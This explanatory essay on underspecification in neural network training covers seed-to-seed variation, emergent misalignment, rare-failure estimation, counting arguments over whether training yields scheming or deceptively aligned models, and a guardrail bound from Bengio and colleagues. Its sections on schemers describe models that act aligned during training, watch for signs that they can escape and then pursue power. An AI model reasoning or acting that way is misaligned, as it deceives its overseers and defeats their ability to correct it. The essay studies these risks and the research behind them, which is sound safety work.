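Suppose a group of safe models and a group of unsafe models all give the same outputs on the training inputs. Then either all of them fit the labels or none do. If they all fit, each group's chance of fitting is 1, so the odds between the groups are the same as under the base measure.

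In the controller example, functions A and C give the same answers on the six labelled inputs. A fills 60 per cent of the solution set and C fills 15 per cent, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A. Any number of further examples of those six inputs would leave these odds unchanged. A label for 110 would not change them either, because A and C both answer 0 there, so only a label for 111 can distinguish the two functions.

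The argument also applies to language models, which do not fit their training text exactly. If two models give every training token the same probability, they have the same loss, and a Bayesian learner does not change the odds between them.

Training data can reveal ordinary errors because they occur on inputs like the training examples. A model that is wrong on a fraction *q* of these inputs fits *n* random examples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The table shows this probability for three models.

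| How often the model is wrong on the training distribution | 10,000 examples | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input in 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ | below 10^(−436,000) |
| One input in a million | 99% | 37% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training data quickly rules out models that make common errors, but it takes more data to rule out models whose errors are rare. No amount of training data rules out a model that fails only outside the training distribution, and error bounds on that distribution do not limit such failures.

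More data can still change the safe fraction of the whole solution set by removing other models. If B filled 5 per cent of the set and D filled 20 per cent, instead of the reverse, a label for 110 would remove both and raise the safe fraction from 65 to 80 per cent. The odds between A and C would still be 4 to 1.

The odds can also shift if the groups include models that fit slightly less well, which is why the free-energy comparison can increasingly favour one of two solutions with equal loss. Training can shift the odds too, because it need not pick functions in proportion to their volume. In the controller example, training turns odds of 4 to 1 in favour of A into odds of 5 to 3 in favour of C.

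UK AISI describes a worst case in which a "deceptively misaligned" model behaves just like an aligned one during training, then pursues harmful goals after deployment. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that there can be unsafe models that no practical test of their outputs can distinguish from safe ones.

### Underspecification and Rashomon sets

In statistics, a Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. The name comes from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set resembles a solution set, except that its margin is measured from the lowest achievable error, which may be above zero. The underspecified training pipelines that D'Amour and colleagues studied could return many different models from such a set.

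D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Its two parameters are β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D*, the average number of days an infection lasts. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, and early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and *D* is 10 and when β is 0.7 and *D* is 2. In the first case, 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second, only about 4.5 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of *D*.

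### Repeating the training with different seeds

Large networks have too many parameters for this kind of analysis, so researchers repeat training with different random seeds and compare the results. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

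On ordinary test sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers also tested pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19 per cent. Many copies had learned the shortcut of accepting the second sentence if all its words appeared in the first. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work showing that copies relying on this shortcut and copies using grammar lay in separate low-loss regions of parameter space.

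D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet50, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on altered ones. They also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The fine-tuned models performed similarly on the task, but the correlation between how strongly a model associated occupations with women and the share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

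Some variation between runs comes from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but an estimated 0.21 for an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Noise of this size can explain small differences between runs, but not a range from 0 to 66 per cent.

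*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studied small language models trained to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" The correct rule in English is to move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front. A simpler rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. Every question in the training data fitted both rules, but the test questions fitted only the correct one. Of 80 six-layer models that differed only in their random seed, most scored 100 per cent on the test and some scored 0. The three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule consistently.

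The training data also contained sentences that the models did not have to turn into questions. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of these sentences that had a structure that encourages the correct rule. Raising the share to 10 per cent increased average test accuracy from almost 0 to about 80 per cent, but some models learned the wrong rule even when the share was 100 per cent. Data can therefore change which rule models learn even if the rules agree on every input it contains. A likely reason is that these sentences favour networks that represent grammatical structure, and such networks are more likely to apply the correct rule to questions. Developers might be able to make safe behaviour more likely in a similar way.

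The training loss may not reveal such a split. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a small Qwen model, replaced the last layers of each with random weights, and retrained the copies on news articles and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some copies learned to answer in the required multiple-choice format and others scored almost zero. Yet the distribution of the 80 training losses had a single smooth peak.

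Repeated pretraining of whole language models gives less extreme results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size had similar accuracy, except for two runs in which the training loss spiked, but they often answered individual questions differently. Their agreement was about 0.5, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions converged more slowly and less reliably for rare words than for common ones.

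The most direct evidence on safety comes from Chang and colleagues, who used 25 pretraining datasets. For each dataset, they took three billion-parameter models pretrained with different seeds and ran the same safety training twice, separately, on each one, producing 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse about 3,200 prompts designed to get past its safety training. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seeds differed, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the datasets differed as well.

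The choice of dataset had more influence on how often a model failed, accounting for about half of the variation between models. Which prompts caused the failures depended mainly on the pretraining run. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated a run with its original seed on their own hardware, the new model was barely more similar to the original than one trained with a different seed was.

Fine-tuning can add variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning models five times in each setting. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

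### Narrow and broad misalignment

Models that behave differently can also fit the same narrow set of bad fine-tuning examples. If the examples are all insecure code, a model can fit them by writing insecure code and behaving normally otherwise, or by becoming harmful in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly harmful after this fine-tuning, which they called emergent misalignment.

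Turner, Soligo and colleagues then produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They also compared how much the narrow and broad solutions each needed to change the weights, and how stable each was when they disturbed the weights. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, summarise the result as showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach. This result fits the volume hypothesis, since a solution that tolerates larger disturbances tends to have a larger local volume. But the comparison covers particular solutions and does not give the total volume of either kind.

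In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for a less harmful solution by training one model on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. None produced a model that fitted the data at least as well and was clearly better aligned on other questions. Every run started from the same model, so the search may have missed narrow solutions elsewhere.

Other experiments suggest that the broad solution is not inevitable. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. They compared each result with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, to rule out harm that any fine-tuning might cause. Two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and the other seven with neither. For example, insecure code lowered Llama 3.1 70B's alignment score by 2.06 points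 out of 10 with one seed, but by only 0.99 points with the other, which was not statistically significant.

The broad misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training before this happened and keep at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. The models' behaviour on other questions therefore depended on when training stopped, even though the training data were the same.

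The division into narrow and broad solutions may also be too simple. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's response tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content. Models fine-tuned on the code versions gave about half as many misaligned answers on average.

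Researchers also disagree about which models are most susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, whereas *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size among eight models and 13 datasets. The latter study did not repeat the 104 model-dataset combinations with several seeds because of the cost, so some differences between them may be due to chance.

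### How many runs would be enough

Suppose a training method produces an unsafe model with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent runs all produce safe models is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper limit on *p* after *n* runs without a failure:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works for large *n* because ln 0.05 is about −3.

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure probability |
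|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

Even at $1,000 per run, three million runs would cost $3 billion, and training a leading language model costs far more than $1,000.

The formula also requires independent runs. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT, and they expected copies with separate pretraining to vary even more. If pretraining determines whether a model is safe, 100 fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model count as a single run, and the upper limit is 95 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

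Testers also have to recognise an unsafe model when training produces one. If they never try input 111, they will count a controller that computes C as safe. They would also count a deceptive model as safe if it behaved well in every test, so even three million successful runs would not put an upper limit on the probability of producing one.

Unsafe models can be common in the solution set even if few training runs produce one. Every run uses the same architecture and optimiser, and draws its starting weights from the same distribution. The runs also train on the same examples, so their updates tend to push the weights in similar directions. In Chen and El Alaoui's linear classifiers, for example, gradient descent from zero always leaves the weights at zero in the dimensions that the data do not determine, whereas random solutions vary in those dimensions.

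D'Amour and colleagues call repeated training a conservative test. If the runs behave differently, the data have left that behaviour open, but even if they all behave the same, the solution set may still contain many models that behave differently. For a developer who plans to use the same training method again, the fraction of runs that produce a safe model is more useful than the fraction of the solution set that is safe. However, the result for runs could change with a new optimiser or dataset.

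### Estimating rare failures in one model

A developer can also estimate how often the finished model would fail on some distribution of inputs, without repeating the training. If the failures are too rare to appear in a random sample, the developer needs another way to estimate their probability. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* explains that this matters for deception because a system whose goal is to avoid human control might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision is bound to fail.

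In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton compared several ways to estimate such probabilities. One, importance sampling, more often draws inputs that seem likely to cause the output, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose one input in a billion causes a failure, and the altered distribution makes these inputs ten million times more common. About one draw in 100 then finds a failure, and dividing this rate by ten million recovers the original probability.

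Another approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to values that would produce the rare output, so it does not need to find an input that causes a failure. But in Wu and Hilton's tests on small language models, the two versions of importance sampling were more accurate on average. In one model, their average losses were 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 and 5.8 for the two methods that extrapolated from activations.

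According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no input that causes the rarest outputs, so its estimate of their probability is zero. Extrapolating from activations tends to overestimate rare probabilities, because extreme activations are more common than the fitted distribution allows. The paper also describes a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one input in ten reaches the first level of some danger score, and one in ten of the inputs at each level reaches the next, the probability of reaching the twelfth level is 10⁻¹².

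The Alignment Research Center wants to find signs of danger in the structure of the network. Suppose a network acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. A random search would not find such an input, but someone who understood the features could calculate the probability. If the features tend to occur together, the true probability could be much higher.

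The Center hopes to use such estimates to detect deceptive models. Even a deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests would probably sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity to cause harm. These mistakes could be too rare for testers to find, but they would still make catastrophic behaviour much more likely than in a benign model, which would have to produce a complex harmful action by accident. A rough estimate might therefore be enough to distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. So far, the Center's methods have not outperformed importance sampling.

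This could distinguish between models that fit the training data equally well. The networks that compute functions A and C have different weights, and an analysis of those weights could show that C fails on 111. But the estimate still depends on the chosen distribution of inputs, and it would miss C's failure if that distribution never included 111. The Center's approach also needs an automatic detector of catastrophic actions, and nobody yet knows how to build a reliable one.

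## Counting arguments about deceptive models

Training data cannot distinguish a deceptive model from a safe one that gives the same outputs, so their relative odds depend on the base measure and on any bias in training. Some researchers use the counting argument to claim that deceptive models must be far more common. They argue that a model with almost any goal could behave well in training for strategic reasons, whereas few goals would lead it to value good behavior for its own sake.

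### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Such a model must understand that it is in training and care about something beyond the current episode, the period over which training pushes it to earn reward.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't a schemer gets a high reward only if it wants gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, provided it wants them over the long term and expects good behaviour in training to help it get them. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to good performance for other reasons, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting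 argument.

The strict version assumes that training is equally likely to pick any model that gets a high reward, so Carlsmith does not rely on it. A visitor who prefers Mexican food may still choose a Mexican restaurant in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Training could similarly be biased toward a whole class of models. If each step of gradient descent halved the remaining possibilities, 100 steps could overcome a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals to each goal that is not schemer-like.

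Carlsmith finds the "hazy" version of the counting argument persuasive. A model could become a schemer in many ways and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids it. Carlsmith admits that this reasoning is informal, and combines it with other considerations to estimate a probability of about 25 per cent that training would produce a schemer. The estimate assumes a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than a human, understands its situation, and is trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks.

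Both versions assume that scheming is a good strategy for the model. Carlsmith points out that training might continue to change a model's goals even while the model schemes. A model that expected this would have less reason to scheme, so many of the goals in the count would no longer produce good behaviour in training.

### Hubinger's simplicity argument

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) weighs models by simplicity. Hubinger assumes training so thorough that any successful model must fully understand what its developers want, and compares three kinds of model that could meet this standard.

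| Kind of model | Why it behaves well in training | What its objective must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | It has the intended goal | The whole intended goal |
| Corrigibly aligned | It wants to find out what the developers want and do it | A reliable way to identify what they want |
| Deceptively aligned | It has a different long-term goal and plays along for now | Any long-term goal, however simple |

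Hubinger divides each model into a picture of the world, a planning procedure and an objective. The two aligned kinds of model and the deceptive kind need roughly the same picture of the world and planning ability, so they differ mainly in their objectives. As the intended goal becomes more complex, the aligned objectives take more bits to specify, while the deceptive one does not. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, deception eventually becomes the most likely result.

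The deceptive model's one disadvantage is that it must do extra computation to work out that it should act as if it were aligned. A bias towards fast models would therefore favour aligned models. Hubinger expects this bias to be weak, because developers gain by building larger models that compute more. In translation experiments that Hubinger cites, the smallest networks that could fit the training data generalised worst. Hubinger concludes that deception is the default outcome of machine learning.

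### The same argument applied to overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responds with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, but one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore many more ways to overfit than to generalise, so training should almost always produce a network that overfits.

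Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from problems to answers. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit a training set of 992 problems. If training picked one of them at random, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering each unseen problem correctly, however many other problems it had learned. But networks trained on this task do generalise.

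Belrose and Pope also show that networks can represent bad functions. Other researchers had trained poisoned networks, like the one whose volume Scherlis and Belrose measured. These fitted the training images almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5 per cent. Bad solutions therefore existed close to the good one, but ordinary training did not reach them.

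The example shows that training is not more likely to produce one kind of function just because there are more functions of that kind. Under a uniform measure over functions, the answers on unseen inputs are independent of the answers on seen ones, so learning is impossible. Counting parameter settings instead can also be misleading. In Alexander and colleagues' wide matrix models, gradient descent finds a good solution even though almost all solutions are poor.

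### Which measure over goals

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides the possibilities. Treating "the model schemes" and "the model does not scheme" as equally likely gives a 50 per cent probability of scheming, while treating every goal as equally likely gives close to 100 per cent.

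*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the chance that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method samples uniformly, but over a different quantity.

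One commenter on the post replied that the exact measure hardly matters, because friendly goals make up a tiny share under almost any measure not designed to favour them. The post's author answered that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but evolution produces legs easily. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, similarly compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist claim that evolution could not have found working proteins because so few possible proteins work.

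For neural networks, the choice of measure is less arbitrary than in Bertrand's paradox, because developers choose the distribution of starting weights. That distribution, together with a loss band and a test for scheming, determines what fraction of solutions scheme. Nobody has calculated this fraction, and the commenter's claim about random networks would not establish it, because the networks that fit the training data can have very different goals from the rest.

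### Hubinger's answer and Turner's criticism

In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions is unsound but denied having done so. He argued that the count should include every program that computes a function. A simple function such as a straight line has many, because irrelevant bits can follow a short program. Programs that compute a straight line through the data therefore outnumber those that memorise the data, and the counting argument no longer predicts overfitting.

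Hubinger's formal version of the counting argument uses an idealised computer that reads a program bit by bit, with each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. A particular program of L bits then has probability 2^(−L), so a shorter program is more likely than a longer one. Belrose and Pope replied that there is no reason to expect conclusions about such a machine to apply to neural networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random networks favour simple functions, which supports part of Hubinger's assumption. But their functions had seven input bits, and nobody has shown that the same bias makes some goals more likely than others in a capable model.

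The AI researcher Alex Turner also criticised the argument in 2024. Turner wrote that rescuing it would require estimating how much of the parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. Turner also doubted that Hubinger had been counting parameter settings all along, because Hubinger's 2022 talk describes essentially one internally aligned model, although many parameter settings would produce the same behaviour. Hubinger replied that the talk was a simplified explanation, and a co-author of one of Hubinger's earlier papers said that they had never seriously considered counting functions.

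Turner concluded that without the counting argument, the probability of scheming falls sharply. Commenters asked why the probability should start low, since refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming. One agreed that scheming was unlikely but put the chance at about 5 per cent. Turner's claim covered only models trained to predict text and then lightly trained on human feedback. Several commenters expected developers to build powerful systems with long reinforcement learning on practical tasks, and Turner accepted that such training could be more dangerous.

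### What accuracy on new data shows about goals

Unlike an overfitted network, which makes mistakes on new data, a schemer may have learned the task perfectly and give correct answers because they serve its plan. The success of deep learning therefore shows that training avoids solutions that fail on new examples, but not that it avoids schemers.

Belrose and Pope also cite research showing that networks that do well in training usually do well on somewhat different test data. This research covers moderate changes in the data, and the pattern has exceptions, such as McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT.

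A recent comment on Belrose and Pope's essay offers more direct evidence about goals. Researchers had trained a model to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the model learned to go right instead. Putting the coin elsewhere in only a few per cent of the training levels was enough to make the model learn to seek the coin, although it could have learned some strange rule that matched those levels and failed on others. This suggests that training can be biased towards the intended goal even when many other goals fit the training data.

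Another commenter replied that the game-playing model was far too simple to scheme. Extra levels with the coin in other places rule out many wrong goals for a simple model, such as always going right. But a capable schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so those levels might not rule out any of its wrong goals.

A further objection is that networks generalise well partly because people have learned how to make them do so. A commenter on the same essay explained that when a model generalises badly, developers look for gaps in the data, add more varied examples and try again. The objection is only partly right about overfitting. Networks can generalise without explicit regularisation, although Peleg and Hein's results with different starting weights show that methods do matter. Developers can improve their methods because they can see from mistakes on held-out data when one has failed,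 but a successful schemer would give them no such signal.

### How short a description of deception could be

Carlsmith doubts that schemers gain much of an advantage from having simpler goals. A schemer has to understand concepts such as honesty and reward just as well as an aligned model does. Once a model has a concept, making it a goal may require only a pointer, a short label for the concept. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to label each one. If each parameter stores one bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion for a model with a trillion parameters.

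That saving is negligible if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, but it could be decisive if training picks models by their volume in parameter space. If 50 parameters each have to hold one particular bit, random settings get them all right about once in 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, attempts. Counting goals gives the same ratio, since if almost any of the 2⁵⁰ concepts could serve as a schemer's goal and only one is the intended goal, schemers outnumber aligned models by about 10¹⁵ to 1.

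This result comes from giving all goals labels of equal length, so the ratio depends on how the network stores its goals. Carlsmith suggests that concepts that matter during training may be easier to turn into goals. If the intended goal had a 10-bit label, its probability would be about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10¹⁵. Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay later discussed the same issue. One said that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing, because short descriptions leave more bits free. Another asked what counting adds once each possibility has a weight. The answer depends on those weights, which nobody has measured.

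A deceptive model may also need extra mechanisms, such as a way to recognise when it can safely stop acting aligned. If these took 60 bits to specify, and its goal took 50 fewer bits than an aligned model's, the net difference of 10 bits would favour aligned models by a factor of about 1,000. Hubinger argues that deception adds little complexity because a deceptive model can work out its strategy each time it runs, using planning abilities it needs anyway. Carlsmith thinks the extra reasoning could require more parameters and make the model worse at its tasks. Developers might increase this loss in performance, for example by giving models less time to think.

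Belrose and Pope give two reasons to expect scheming to require a long description. Scheming seems to require chains of reasoning that are hard to carry out in a shallow network, and they regard deep networks as collections of shallower ones. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Both obstacles are plausible, but a model that can already make complex plans has overcome the first. As a commenter noted, anyone who assumes a very capable AI has already assumed it can plan and deceive.

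Their deeper objection is that a network may not store a goal in a separate place. They think a network learns many habits that depend on context, and a goal is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. If so, the possible goals being counted do not correspond to anything in the network. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Wheaton also gives a low estimate in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, which considers AI powerful enough to transform society.

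### Arguments about the path of training

Carlsmith replied that Belrose and Pope had left out arguments about the path of training. In one, a model acquires a long-term goal early because pursuing it happens to earn reward. Later, the model learns enough about training to realise that it should protect the goal by doing what training rewards.

In another scenario, the model understands training while its goal is still imperfect, and gradient descent makes small changes that raise its reward. Since many goals lead to scheming, one of them may be close to the model's current goal. Hubinger describes a similar route, in which training changes the model's goal from getting coins now to getting coins forever. This immediately gives the model a reason to do whatever training rewards.

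Carlsmith acknowledges that gradient descent might not follow this route, because it makes small changes and a half-formed plan to scheme may not raise the reward. An honest goal could also be nearer, since earlier training has already pushed the model towards behaviour that earns reward within the episode. These arguments concern enrichment rather than volume, so they could hold even if schemers are rare among the solutions.

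### Measuring the disagreement in bits

Hubinger proposes measuring the problem by the number of bits by which training favours deceptive models. Developers might overcome ten bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, with modest changes, but ten thousand bits, or odds of about 10³⁰¹⁰ to 1, might require an entirely different way of training.

The published probabilities are much closer together than that. Carlsmith's 25 per cent corresponds to odds of 3 to 1 against scheming, and Belrose and Pope's 0.1 per cent to odds of 999 to 1 against. These odds differ by only about 8 bits, although the two estimates make different assumptions about the model. Current estimates of local volume are far too imprecise to resolve a difference that small.

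To settle the dispute for one training method, researchers would need to repeat the training many times and count the schemers. To find out whether the counting argument explains the result, they would also need to know the total volumes of schemers and of other models in the same loss band. If schemers filled 1,000 times as much volume as safe models, but training produced four safe models for every schemer, the ratio of safe models to schemers would be 4,000 times higher than the ratio of their volumes, a difference of about 12 bits.

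Both measurements require a test for schemers, and no such test exists. Researchers could begin with a harmless substitute, such as the two grammatical rules that Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied. In a network small enough for the Wang–Landau algorithm, they could compare each rule's volume with how often training produces it. That would test whether counting predicts which rule the network learns when both fit the data equally well. However, a grammatical rule is much simpler than a goal.

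## A bound on the share of dangerous models at a given loss

The dispute over deceptive models depends on how common they are within a loss band and how much training favours them, and nobody has measured either. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that the product of two such quantities is an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous model. They argue that this bound is very low for a system that learns only to predict whether statements are true.

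### A predictor behind a guardrail

The system, a design called Scientist AI, centers on a neural network, the predictor, that takes a question and returns a probability. The predictor learns from a fixed collection of statements. Measurements appear there as facts, but most text appears as a record that someone said something, so the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues intend this to keep the predictor from imitating the goals of the people who wrote the text. They list requirements for converting text this way but give no algorithm.

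The predictor's target is a posterior, the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach by updating a broad prior on the data. This posterior is over statements about the world, whereas the one in the sampling experiments was over networks. The training loss measures how far the predictor is from the posterior and is zero only if they agree on every query, so two predictors with zero loss can't disagree. In the controller example, two functions that disagreed on input 111 could both have zero loss because the data had no label for that input.

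But nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so real training would have to approximate it on a sample of queries. Errors on rare queries also add little to an average loss, so Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety queries a minimum weight as a group.

The developers choose a harm H, such as the system's escape from human oversight. Before releasing an answer, a separate program uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the log-odds of H, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the program withholds the answer.

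A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit. Suppose H has a one-in-a-million chance if the system never answers, and the limit is 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. A predictor is then dangerous if deploying it raises the chance above about ten in a million. The definition uses the ideal posterior to judge these chances, so it does not count hazards that the data do not reveal. The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor.

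### The theorem and its proof

Bengio and colleagues divide the range of possible losses into bands of equal width. Under the initialisation distribution, some fraction of the networks in each band is dangerous. Let R be the largest of these fractions. Training can change the fraction in a band, and C is an upper limit on the factor by which it increases, in any band and at any training step. The theorem is

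probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof starts with a single band. At most a fraction R of its networks is dangerous at initialisation, so at most a fraction C × R is dangerous after training. The overall probability is the average of the bands' fractions after training, weighted by how often training ends in each band. Since each of these fractions is at most C × R, their average is too.

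The table shows a hypothetical case with three bands and a C of 1,000.

| Loss band | Dangerous fraction at initialisation | Largest possible fraction after training | Share of training runs that end there |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 1% |
| Middle | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| Low | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 80% |

The weighted average of the third column is about 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem's limit is slightly higher, at 10⁻⁶, because it uses the worst band's fraction for every run.

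Nearly all random networks have a high loss and trained networks have a low loss, but this difference does not count as enrichment in the theorem. C measures only how training selects among networks with similar losses.

If R is 10⁻²⁰ and C is 10⁶, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻¹⁴. If C is 10²⁰, the bound is 1 and the theorem rules out nothing. Training would reach that value of C if it doubled the dangerous fraction 67 times. The proof is simple algebra, so the safety argument depends entirely on the reasons for expecting R and C to be small.

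### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require many errors in the same direction. In one example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and H is severe harm to 100 healthy users. The chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, and the predictor would have to approve perhaps 100 harmful replies per user. Suppose 1 per cent of the predictors in a band make any particular one of these 10,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

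They use independence only to give a sense of scale. A more careful version represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension per query. Within a loss band, the arrow's length is roughly fixed, and in the simplest case every direction is equally likely. Let *u* be the share of the dimensions that matter for the harm. On average, those dimensions account for a share *u* of the arrow's squared length. The probability that they account for a larger share *v* or more is at most

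e^(−dD/2), where D = v ln(v/u) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − u))

and *d* is the number of dimensions.

Suppose there are a million queries, 10,000 of them matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous if these account for at least 2 per cent of the squared length instead of the usual 1 per cent. D is then about 0.0039, and the limit is about 10^(−850), because doubling the share is extremely unlikely with so many dimensions.

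The limit is much weaker if the errors cannot vary separately. A network answers every query with the same weights, so changing the weights to alter one answer usually alters many others. If the errors vary in only 1,000 independent directions, ten of which matter for the harm, *u*, *v* and D stay the same but the limit rises to 14 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors line up with directions that fill much of the loss band's volume.

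A single internal feature could coordinate the errors in this way. Suppose one predictor in a million has a feature that makes gradual manipulation look harmless, so it approves the harmful replies in nearly every conversation. The dangerous fraction is then about one in a million instead of 10^(−20,000). Networks do make errors in groups like this. The copies of BERT that learned McCoy and colleagues' word-matching shortcut got many sentence pairs wrong for the same reason.

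An even simpler case is a predictor that gives the same answer to every question. It estimates the same probability of harm whether the program releases an answer or withholds it, so the estimated increase is always zero and the guardrail lets every reply through, even if the chatbot is harmful. Constant functions like this can be common at initialisation. In the three-bit perceptron, for example, an eighth of the weight settings output 0 on every input.

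Bengio and colleagues suggest that initialising the predictor so that its answers start near 50 per cent would help, because few networks would then give harm a very low probability. But their guardrail compares two probabilities, and the difference between them is zero if both are 50 per cent.

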